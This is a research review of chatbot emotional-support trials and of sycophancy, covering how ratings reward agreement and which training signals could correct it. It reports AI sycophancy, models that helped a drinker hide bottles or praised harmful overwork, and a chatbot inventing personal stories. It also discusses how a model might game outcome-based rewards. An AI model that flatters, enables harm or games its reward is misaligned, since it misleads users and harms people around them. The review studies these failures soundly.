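Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. About 6 to 8% of participants got clearly worse on short measures of depression or anxiety. The rates were similar in all groups, so there was no sign that the advice had harmed some people without changing the average.

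The temporary dip may help explain the slightly worse emotional health in the longer trial. Its participants answered the final health questions in the same session as their last conversation. For half of them, that conversation was about something personal, and they may still have been thinking about it. People in the single-session study answered a month after their conversation. Without a later follow-up, we can't tell how much of the 0.06 difference would have lasted.

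At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. People who had followed the advice rated this about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. But this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People already motivated to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice was.

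On average, the personal-advice group and the hobby group answered this question similarly, and their well-being didn't differ either. Asking people weeks later therefore worked better here than in Zech and Rimé's experiments, where people who had talked about an upsetting event found the session more useful but recovered no more than the others. One reason may be that everyone in the advice trial had a pleasant conversation with the same chatbot, which would have made it harder for people to conclude that they had received the treatment and the others hadn't.

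The researchers also had an AI score the conversations for sycophancy. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an unplanned analysis, though, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that scored higher on either of two parts of the score, flattery of the user and seeking validation. If this holds up, flattery could affect what people do as well as how they rate a reply. But people who invite flattery may also tend to take advice.

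The result doesn't show that advice from an AI is useless. A single 20-minute conversation is a small intervention, and most people brought fairly minor problems. A good suggestion about a sore knee could help someone without changing their score on a broad measure of well-being. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so both kinds may have helped a little. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, although fewer than 1% of participants would have received one.

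### Chatbots that know their users

In the advice trial, half of the people who discussed personal issues used a chatbot that had details about them and their problem, which could help it tailor its support. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked these details, but they were still no better off than the hobby group.

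In the longer trial, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made no clear difference to ratings, mood or health. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. But even people whose chatbot had no memory thought the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones, so a friendly tone can apparently make people feel known.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked at personalisation more closely. People talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and 992 of them provided usable data for all five. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

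People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful and competent. These ratings rose about equally fast for all three versions, even though people noticed which ones were personalised. Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because it was odd for a chatbot they had just started using to have so much information about them. This effect shrank over the week.

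The rising ratings contrast with the four-week trial, where the warm chatbot became less engaging over time and people who discussed personal matters came to find it less helpful. The studies used different models and questions, so study length may not explain the difference. But if ratings rise in the first week and fall later, a developer who tests a chatbot for five days could misjudge how people will feel about it after a month.

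After the five days, people whose chatbot was unpersonalised or only remembered their conversations were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. People whose chatbot had a profile of them did not show this drop. The reason is unclear, and the study had no group without AI, so people's answers might have changed anyway. The reported results cover how people saw the chatbot, its advice and themselves, but not their mental health, so they can't show whether people who felt closer to the chatbot benefited.

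In a trial run before the main study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions to stop this. A developer who looked only at ratings might not have noticed the problem.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Trials of chatbots designed for treatment have had more encouraging results. The best known of these chatbots is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues they wrote using established psychotherapy methods. They tested it with 210 US adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, randomly giving 106 of them access and putting the rest on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), people used Therabot for about six hours on average, and depressive symptoms among those with depression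 fell by 51%.

That percentage overstates what Therabot achieved, because people on the waiting list also improved. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an academic's review of the trial for The Mental Elf, reports that after eight weeks depression had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27. The waiting-list group therefore improved more than half as much without the chatbot. The 3.7-point difference is still a sizeable benefit, and anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

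A larger trial tested Kai, a chatbot that combines exercises from several kinds of therapy with open conversation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues followed 995 distressed Israeli students who spent 12 weeks with Kai, in face-to-face group therapy or on a waiting list. Anxiety and well-being improved more with Kai than in either other group, and depression improved more with Kai than on the waiting list.

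The students who used Kai did not improve much themselves. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), another report on the trial, gives average scores for 977 students. The table compares these scores with the Therabot results.

| Change in symptoms | With the chatbot | On the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot: depression after 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 |
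| Therabot: depression after 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Kai: depression after 12 weeks | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| Kai: anxiety after 12 weeks | −0.9 | +1.2 |

More than half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list came from students on the list getting worse. Kai may have protected students during a hard few months. But anxiety also rose by 1.2 points in group therapy, so doing better than group therapy on anxiety was not a demanding test. The advantage over the waiting list was still there three months later among the 64% of students who answered.

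### Why the results differ

The people in the therapy trials had more room to improve than those in the UK trials. Therabot's users had symptoms serious enough to need treatment, and Kai's were students who had reported distress and wanted help. The UK trials recruited from the general population, where many people were presumably doing fine. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a purpose-built app, Flourish, on 486 US students who did not have to be distressed to take part. After six weeks, students with the app had somewhat more positive feelings and were less lonely than students on a waiting list, but their depression and anxiety were no different. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

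When the researchers asked what using Flourish had been like, 58% of students said, without being prompted, that their well-being had improved. Cachia and colleagues treat these comments as support for their other results. But there are no comparable comments from the students on the waiting list, who had no app to comment on, and the women in the Melbourne debriefing trial praised sessions that did not help prevent depression.

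The chatbots also did different things. Therabot and Kai guided people through therapeutic techniques, and staff were ready to handle emergencies. Therabot's staff also read its messages after it sent them, and contacted users 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply. The four-week UK trial used a general model that had no treatment to deliver, and the researchers adjusted its warmth. Therabot's developers say in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) that companion chatbots can be highly engaging, but that nobody trains or evaluates them to treat clinical symptoms.

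The one direct comparison doesn't support the idea that design explains the difference. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without one, by almost the same amount (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations). There was no clear effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on well-being. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good, and only 39% of the therapy group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

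The choice of comparison group may therefore explain much of the contrast with the UK trials. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, while people with a new chatbot may expect to feel better and answer the questionnaires accordingly. Everyone in the UK trials had a chatbot to talk to, so such expectations should have affected the groups more equally. Therabot might have done less well if compared with 20 minutes of chat about hobbies, and the warm version of Llama might have looked beneficial if compared with a waiting list.

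*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined trials in university students and found the same contrast. Chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with waiting lists or other minimal help, but showed no reliable benefit compared with another chatbot. The second result comes from two small trials of the same chatbot, and the true effect could be anything from a substantial benefit to a substantial harm.

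Trials without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate symptoms who used a therapy chatbot. Their average depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial also improved, so it would be unwise to credit all of this drop to the chatbot. The researchers also classified 57% of users as not responding.

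### When a bond goes with recovery

Some evidence from the therapy trials also supports users' judgments. Students who felt a stronger therapeutic alliance with Kai (roughly, trust and a sense of working together) used it more and improved more. In the study by Hull and colleagues, people who reported a good alliance early on also had better outcomes. Similarly, clients in human therapy who see their therapist as empathic tend to do better.

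The four-week UK trial is a reason not to train a chatbot to maximise such feelings, because its warm versions made people feel considerably more understood but their health did not improve. In the therapy studies, people who were already getting better may have felt more warmly towards the chatbot, or the exercises may have produced both the improvement and the trust. Alliance also covers more than warmth, since someone can feel that they are working well with a formal provider. A developer might therefore learn more by asking users whether the chatbot is helping with what they came for than by asking whether it understands them, but none of these trials compared the two questions as predictors of recovery.

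## Studies of AI validation: what raters miss and what they reward

Users can misjudge which of two replies is better in two ways. They can give both about the same score, or they can score the worse one higher. People who talked about a distressing film made the first mistake, because they didn't clearly rate reframing higher even though it made the film less upsetting. A reward model learns nothing useful from equal scores, but when the worse reply scores higher, the model learns to prefer it.

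### Friend and therapist replies

Chi and colleagues, who measured soothing, reframing and endorsement separately, also tested how the three change with the role a chatbot plays. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. It answered each post three times: once with no extra instructions, once after being told it was the writer's close friend, and once after being told it was the writer's licensed therapist. The table shows how the instructions changed the replies, in standard deviations.

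| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but they had opposite effects on reframing and endorsement. Compared with the therapist replies, the friend replies more often stated a guess about someone's motives or the future as fact (by 13 percentage points) and more often agreed about who was to blame (by 7 points). They were no more likely to intensify the person's emotions. For example, "She clearly doesn't value you" would count as endorsement even if it were written calmly to someone whose friend has gone silent.

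Replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on endorsement than replies to requests for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider for venting. Venting posts also contained far more all-or-nothing language, so the model agreed most with people who described their situation in the most absolute terms.

The researchers then showed 94 US adults one post each, with its three replies in random order. The participants didn't know that an AI had written the replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the default replies 2.73 for helpfulness, the friend replies 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78. The difference between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance for treating ratings as equivalent. A developer with only these ratings would have no reason to think that the role made any difference.

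Participants also marked which of the nine behaviours they saw in each reply. Chi and colleagues compared the majority view of about three participants per reply with the judgments of two annotators from a professional counselling programme. Both annotators saw some form of endorsement in 30 cases, and the majority of participants saw it in 18 of those (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

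It is tempting to conclude that ordinary people have a special blind spot for endorsement, but the other figures don't really support this.

| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority saw it when both experts did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

Lay raters were about as good at telling whether a reply contained endorsement as whether it contained soothing. They caught more of the soothing mainly because they reported it more readily, including when it wasn't there. But individual raters agreed less about endorsement (.08, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about soothing (.29), so a single user's opinion about endorsement would be especially unreliable.

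The experts also had trouble identifying endorsement. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was .80 for soothing, .69 for reframing and only .40 for endorsement. The 60% figure uses only cases in which both experts saw endorsement, and these were probably the clearest ones.

People can also tell replies apart and still rate them equally. Some may like endorsement while others dislike it, or they may not care about it. The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist replies was only about 0.3 standard deviations in the full set, so even a fairly strong preference for agreement would have changed the average ratings very little. Participants rated the desirability of the friend replies at 2.93 and the therapist replies at 2.67, though the differences between the three roles were not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that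 endorsement can change without showing up in helpfulness ratings, but it can't rule out a slight preference for endorsement.

These raters were judging replies to other people's posts. Someone who had written the post might be less likely to recognise agreement, because it would sound true to them. Nobody followed up the people who wrote the posts or showed them the replies, so the study can't show that the friend replies would have left anyone worse off.

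### Advice about conflicts with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence of bias in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

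The table shows how people who received approval differed from people who received disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, reply style varied | Imagined dilemma, human or AI label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
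| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Of the participants who received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

Ratings of the imagined dilemmas were clearly biased, since people gave higher marks to the reply that left them surer of a position most outsiders thought was wrong. The live chats are closer to real use, but nobody established who was at fault in those conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and a disapproving chatbot could have persuaded them to make an apology they didn't owe.

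A reply that discourages an apology also harms someone outside the conversation. Suppose the person with the silent friend had said something cruel when they last met, and a chatbot tells them they have nothing to be sorry for. The user may be happy with that answer for years, while the friend goes without an apology and has no chance to rate the reply. Giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction, as OpenAI said it would after withdrawing its GPT-4o update, would not solve this problem, nor would measuring the user's distress a month later.

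Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many didn't notice it was taking their side. In the experiment that varied the label, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more influenced by its approval. Raters can therefore favor agreement while believing they are rewarding good judgment.

The researchers also varied the replies' style and supposed author. A warm, human-like style made no clear difference to people's judgments about the conflict. When people believed a human had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but it had no more influence on them. Approval itself changed their view of the conflict, which is a good reason to separate comfort from endorsement.

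The word "dependence" in the title overstates the evidence, which is that participants said after a single exchange that they would be more likely to come back. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from around the time of GPT-4o and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. These figures may not hold for current models.

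### Liking agreement or disliking criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral ones, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings for approval could therefore mean that people like being told they are right, or only that they dislike being told they are wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially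 likely to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

This suggests that people like agreement and aren't just avoiding criticism. However, the researchers made the neutral version by having a second AI step remove validating language from its replies, which may also have removed some comfort.

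In a three-week experiment by the same group, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions in which they discussed doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better right after them than people with the neutral version. But their emotional well-being was no different, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others.

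This is further evidence of bias, though the drop in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The result also reflects worse on helpfulness ratings than that of the four-week UK trial, where people found warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful. The topics may explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where uncritical agreement was likely to be a mistake.

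In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Some of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' earlier results on conflicts may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise. But the two teams measured different things, and someone can consider the other person's perspective and still not apologise.

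In more ordinary tasks, dislike of criticism seems to matter more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policy questions with a chatbot or get its feedback on emails they had written. People rated a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the default, even though it was far better at keeping to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back (81.9% against 59.6%). But versions instructed to be sycophantic got no higher ratings than the default.

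The default version already sided with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test, so people may have had all the agreement they wanted. The experiments also had only about 50 people per version in each task, so they could have missed a modest preference for more agreement.

People do notice flattery when it is blatant. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people conflict scenarios with AI replies that ranged from critical to glorifying the user. Participants trusted the AI most and rated it most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive, and both ratings fell as the praise grew stronger. Warmth ratings mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts, the scenarios closest to emotional support, they rose again for the most extreme flattery.

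*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also found that people thought well of AI that scored high on "excitement", one of the scale's three components of sycophancy, but not of AI that scored high on "obsequiousness".

These results are consistent if people dislike praise that seems meant to please them but like agreement that seems to be an honest opinion. Training on their ratings would then remove the gushing praise and leave the calm endorsement that Chi and colleagues found in the friend replies. The chatbot would seem less sycophantic, and users would have less reason to distrust its agreement.

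### Why bias is harder to correct than blindness

The training formula from the GPT-4o discussion shows how blind and biased ratings affect a chatbot differently. Suppose a model starts out writing balanced and endorsing replies equally often, and the penalty strength β is again 0.2. Users' ratings are either blind, meaning they don't reflect the difference between the two replies, or biased, meaning 60% of users prefer the endorsing one. The developer then adds another signal that scores the balanced reply 0.2 higher. The table shows the share of endorsing replies after training.

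| Users' ratings | Ratings alone | Ratings plus the other signal |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to endorsement | 50% | 27% |
| 60% prefer endorsement | 88% | 74% |

If ratings are blind to endorsement, a weak training signal from another source is enough to reduce it without lowering users' approval. If ratings are biased toward endorsement, the same signal barely helps. A stronger signal would work, but users would like the resulting chatbot less, so a company that competes for users has a reason not to use that signal.

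The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them. The kind of failure a study finds also matters. If the equal ratings in Chi and colleagues' study are typical of real users, developers could make chatbots endorse less without users minding. If the preferences that Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues found are typical, users would notice the change and dislike it.

### Supportive instructions and unsafe replies

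Developers can also make a chatbot more validating just by changing its instructions. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested how this affects safety. They used an AI to write 80 messages about stress, eating and body image, loneliness, and alcohol or drugs. Each message described an unhealthy behaviour and invited the chatbot to go along with it. Six models answered every message under three sets of instructions, giving 1,440 replies.

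In one version, the model had no instructions. In another, the researchers told it to be supportive, empathetic and friendly. In the third, they told it to make the user feel deeply understood and accepted, and to "strongly validate the user's feelings". GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 2 on six qualities, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand.

| Quality of the reply | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
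|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing or enabling harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The supportive instructions raised empathy with no significant loss of safety. The strongly validating ones did not raise empathy further, and every safety score fell. In one case, a student was rewriting an assignment for the tenth time at three in the morning, after cancelling plans with friends. Most models praised the student's "unwavering commitment to excellence" and helped polish the work. When a user who was drinking alone asked how to hide the bottles from their family, several models explained how. Other replies briefly mentioned a danger but still helped with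 the plan.

The models were instructed to validate feelings, but four of the six also validated what the user was doing. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2, stayed about as safe as before. Asking a model for more comfort can therefore lead it to endorse more, but it doesn't have to. Similarly, the therapist instructions made GPT-5.6 soothe more and endorse less.

No users rated these replies, so the study can't show whether their ratings would have been blind or biased. It does show that a developer who scored replies only for empathy could not have told the supportive instructions from the strongly validating ones. Users might have preferred the unsafe replies, which gave what the messages asked for, but that is a guess. The messages were designed to elicit unsafe answers, so the scores don't show how often models give such answers in ordinary use.

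### When agreement is right

A chatbot needs to agree with people sometimes to support them well. Chi and colleagues point out that moral agreement can affirm someone who has been treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build rapport while leaving room for other explanations. Their endorsement score counts agreement whether or not the user is right, so a high score does not by itself indicate harm.

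Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a manager read the user's medical records aloud in a meeting. Replying "That was wrong" endorses the user's view, and it is the right answer if the account is accurate. Looking for the manager's side of the story would probably feel like an insult. But "He did it to force you out" would state a motive that neither the user nor the chatbot can know.

Endorsement can also mean agreeing with people who blame themselves. If someone calls themselves selfish for wanting one evening off, it is kinder to disagree.

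To tell whether raters reward agreement when it is deserved, researchers have to assess the user's claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* did this for three collections of human choices between AI replies, using an AI grader to judge the claims in users' messages and score how far each reply agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the reply that agreed more than the one that agreed less.

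| Claim in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken claims about morals or other people | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Paid crowdworkers rated replies for HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. In both datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right, so their ratings carry some of the information a reward model needs. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, people favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

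Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. The result therefore fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. But the three collections also differ in their messages, models and instructions to raters, and an AI's judgment that someone is mistaken about a moral question is open to dispute.

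Penalising all endorsement could also push a chatbot towards brushing people off. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, collected human and AI replies to Reddit posts and looked for misplaced cheerfulness, such as telling someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking and move on. It was more common in the AI replies than in the human ones, especially when people wrote about grief or anxiety. The AI was a very small model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current chatbots. But a developer who tracked only endorsement would count "stop overthinking" as a success, because it would score zero.

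## Training on later outcomes, expert judgement and stated needs

Whether users overlook endorsement in their ratings or favour it, a developer needs another signal to correct those ratings. Researchers have proposed several such signals and trained chatbots on some of them. A developer can ask for ratings later, have experts or AI judges score particular behaviours, use simulated users or community votes, or ask people what they want.

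### Rating a reply once the outcome is known

A user who rates a reply straight away is partly predicting how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a chatbot can influence this prediction, so training on immediate ratings favours replies that make people expect too much. They propose that raters learn the outcome before rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so an AI model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The simulated facts don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making false promises.

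The researchers tested the method on a shopping assistant. The shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. The researchers trained one version on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings and another on their ratings after learning more about what they had bought. They then tested both versions with 200 people.

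| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a test that relied on them, like OpenAI's before the GPT-4o update, would have missed the difference.

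This is strong evidence for hindsight ratings when people can check the outcome, as when a shopper finds out whether the television has 8K resolution. The researchers also simulated restaurant and course advice, but not emotional support, where the outcome is harder to check. The women in the Melbourne debriefing trial, for example, could not find out how they would have felt without the midwife.

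Simulating the outcome is also harder when it depends on another person. In the running example, the simulator would have to predict how the silent friend would respond to the draft message. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort outcomes it can't influence, even if the simulator makes mistakes. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that friends will nearly always reply warmly, the chatbot will still learn to recommend writing to them.

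The method also relies on people being able to judge outcomes independently of what the chatbot told them. In emotional support, the user's resulting beliefs are part of the outcome, and the ratings of Claude conversations suggested that people may stay satisfied with a conversation that left them with a false belief.

### What real follow-ups would cost

Asking real users later would avoid the simulator's mistakes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks later, perhaps from an established questionnaire such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the decision they had discussed. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate their chatbots, and train on them only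 once research had shown that they were valid.

The main difficulty is that a conversation usually has a small effect on how someone is doing weeks later. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer needs roughly this many people for each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the versions, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of invited people respond.

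| True difference | Answers needed per version | Invitations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | about 390 | about 1,300 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 | about 5,200 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,280 | about 20,900 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford this. It could also ask how people felt beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at .7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the 1,570 needed to about 800. But a larger sample doesn't fix the bias if the people who feel worst ignore the invitation.

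Training a reward model on follow-ups is much harder, because the model has to learn which replies helped. Suppose one reply leaves people 0.1 standard deviations better off a month later than another. If two people each get one of these replies, the person who got the better one will report doing better a month later only about 53% of the time. A reward model can pool evidence from many similar messages, but it would need a very large number of follow-ups. Users may also have had 40 other conversations that month, any of which could have made the difference.

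The most practical use of follow-ups is probably to check whether a signal that is easier to collect predicts their results and, if it does, to train on that signal.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three such signals. The one that needs the fewest resources is a score for each reply, based on behaviours that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping people live with uncertainty or consider someone else's perspective. Training a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part would take more resources, but would provide feedback earlier. Comparing whole conversations and favouring those that end in greater clarity or less regret would take the most.

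Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, but no rating of a single reply would reveal this. Reframing is not automatically more honest, because the reframing reply about the silent friend also suggests that her life may explain her silence, and repeating it could have the same effect.

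A model trained on later outcomes can also learn to exploit the measure. If it is rewarded when people report less distress, training will favour anything that leads them to report less, including persuading them to stop caring about a friend they miss.

### Scoring comfort, reframing and endorsement separately

AI judges can already score how much a reply soothes, reframes or endorses. Chi and colleagues compared each of their judges with the average of two counselling-trained experts and found agreement of .63 to .72 across these three behaviours. A developer could run such a judge on every reply and reward soothing while limiting endorsement. Chi and colleagues suggest checking replies for strong endorsement and adding some reframing where appropriate, but they have not tested whether this helps people.

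Separate scores describe a reply but don't show how much of each behaviour a person needs. Somebody has to decide how to weight them, and even the experts agreed only modestly about which replies contained endorsement. The AI judges agreed with each other more closely (.75), but they may share the same mistakes. Whether endorsement is deserved also depends on facts that aren't in the message.

Experts may find it easier to tell whether a chatbot has understood someone than to choose the better reply. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model take three steps before replying: identify the problem, work out how the person felt and decide what kind of support to offer. Trained annotators marked each step right or wrong and compared the final replies. Their agreement was .69 on the steps and .56 on the replies, even though the researchers had dropped replies on which no two annotators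 agreed.

A reward model trained on these labels gives half a point for each correct step and half a point for a reply at least as good as a reference. Understanding the person can therefore add three times as many points as the reply. This scoring could help a chatbot match its support to what a person needs, but the annotators decided what was correct, and the person in distress might have disagreed.

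Developers can also ask raters to judge what would help an advice seeker make progress, even if it is less comforting. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had people with experience of giving advice rank replies by this standard and, separately, by what the seeker would want now. The researchers had trained a small model in two stages, first on AI-written replies that took the same approach as popular human advice, then on quality scores from an AI judge.

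In rankings by 159 raters, the trained model beat the original 49.5% of the time on what people would want now, and 56.3% of the time on what would help them in the longer term. The longer-term rankings were predictions about strangers, and nobody checked them against outcomes. But the two results show that the same raters can favour a reply on one question and not the other, so a developer who asks only what people want now may miss a difference that raters can see.

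The study also found problems with AI judges. Human raters found the trained model's replies slightly more harmful than the original's (by 0.21 points out of 7), while the AI judges had predicted less harm. In another test, one AI judge chose the best of 64 replies to each post. A second judge's scores showed only 56% as much improvement in quality as the first's, and the gap widened as the first judge chose from more replies. AI scores may therefore become less trustworthy as training pushes harder to raise them.

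The training reduced both emotional validation, from 4.36 to 3.57 on a five-point scale, and acceptance of the user's framing, from 4.68 to 3.92. A developer with a separate target for each could have tried to reduce only acceptance of the user's framing.

Training on more scores doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, combined five scores, including empathy and emotional fit, to train GPT-2, a very small and old model. It learned to match the therapist's labelled emotion 99% of the time, up from 67%. But the therapists were characters in a television drama, and their most common label was "neutral". Matching their labels is weak evidence that the model would make a real person feel better.

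### Simulated users and imagined gratitude

Another way to avoid users' ratings is to train on simulated users. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an AI model played people in distress, each with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the reply would make the person feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The score at the end of the conversation was the reward.

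This has an advantage over rating single replies. The chatbot can't see the hidden intention, so it has to work out what the person needs over up to ten turns. Training can therefore reward it for asking a good question early on, even if the question itself doesn't comfort the person.

But the emotion score represents mood during the conversation, and it comes from an AI's prediction of what makes people feel better. The researchers call it "verifiable" because the simulator derives it by explicit steps. They cite earlier work in which the scores correlated with a standard questionnaire about helping relationships. This suggests that the scores partly reflect feeling understood, but doesn't show that they predict recovery.

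The chatbot seems to have learned much the same behaviour as it would have from immediate ratings. Its praise and empathy increased, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Its instructions to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer probably contributed. The category the researchers called "deep empathy" also included agreeing with the user's view through self-disclosure, which can be endorsement, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which is false when the supporter is a chatbot.

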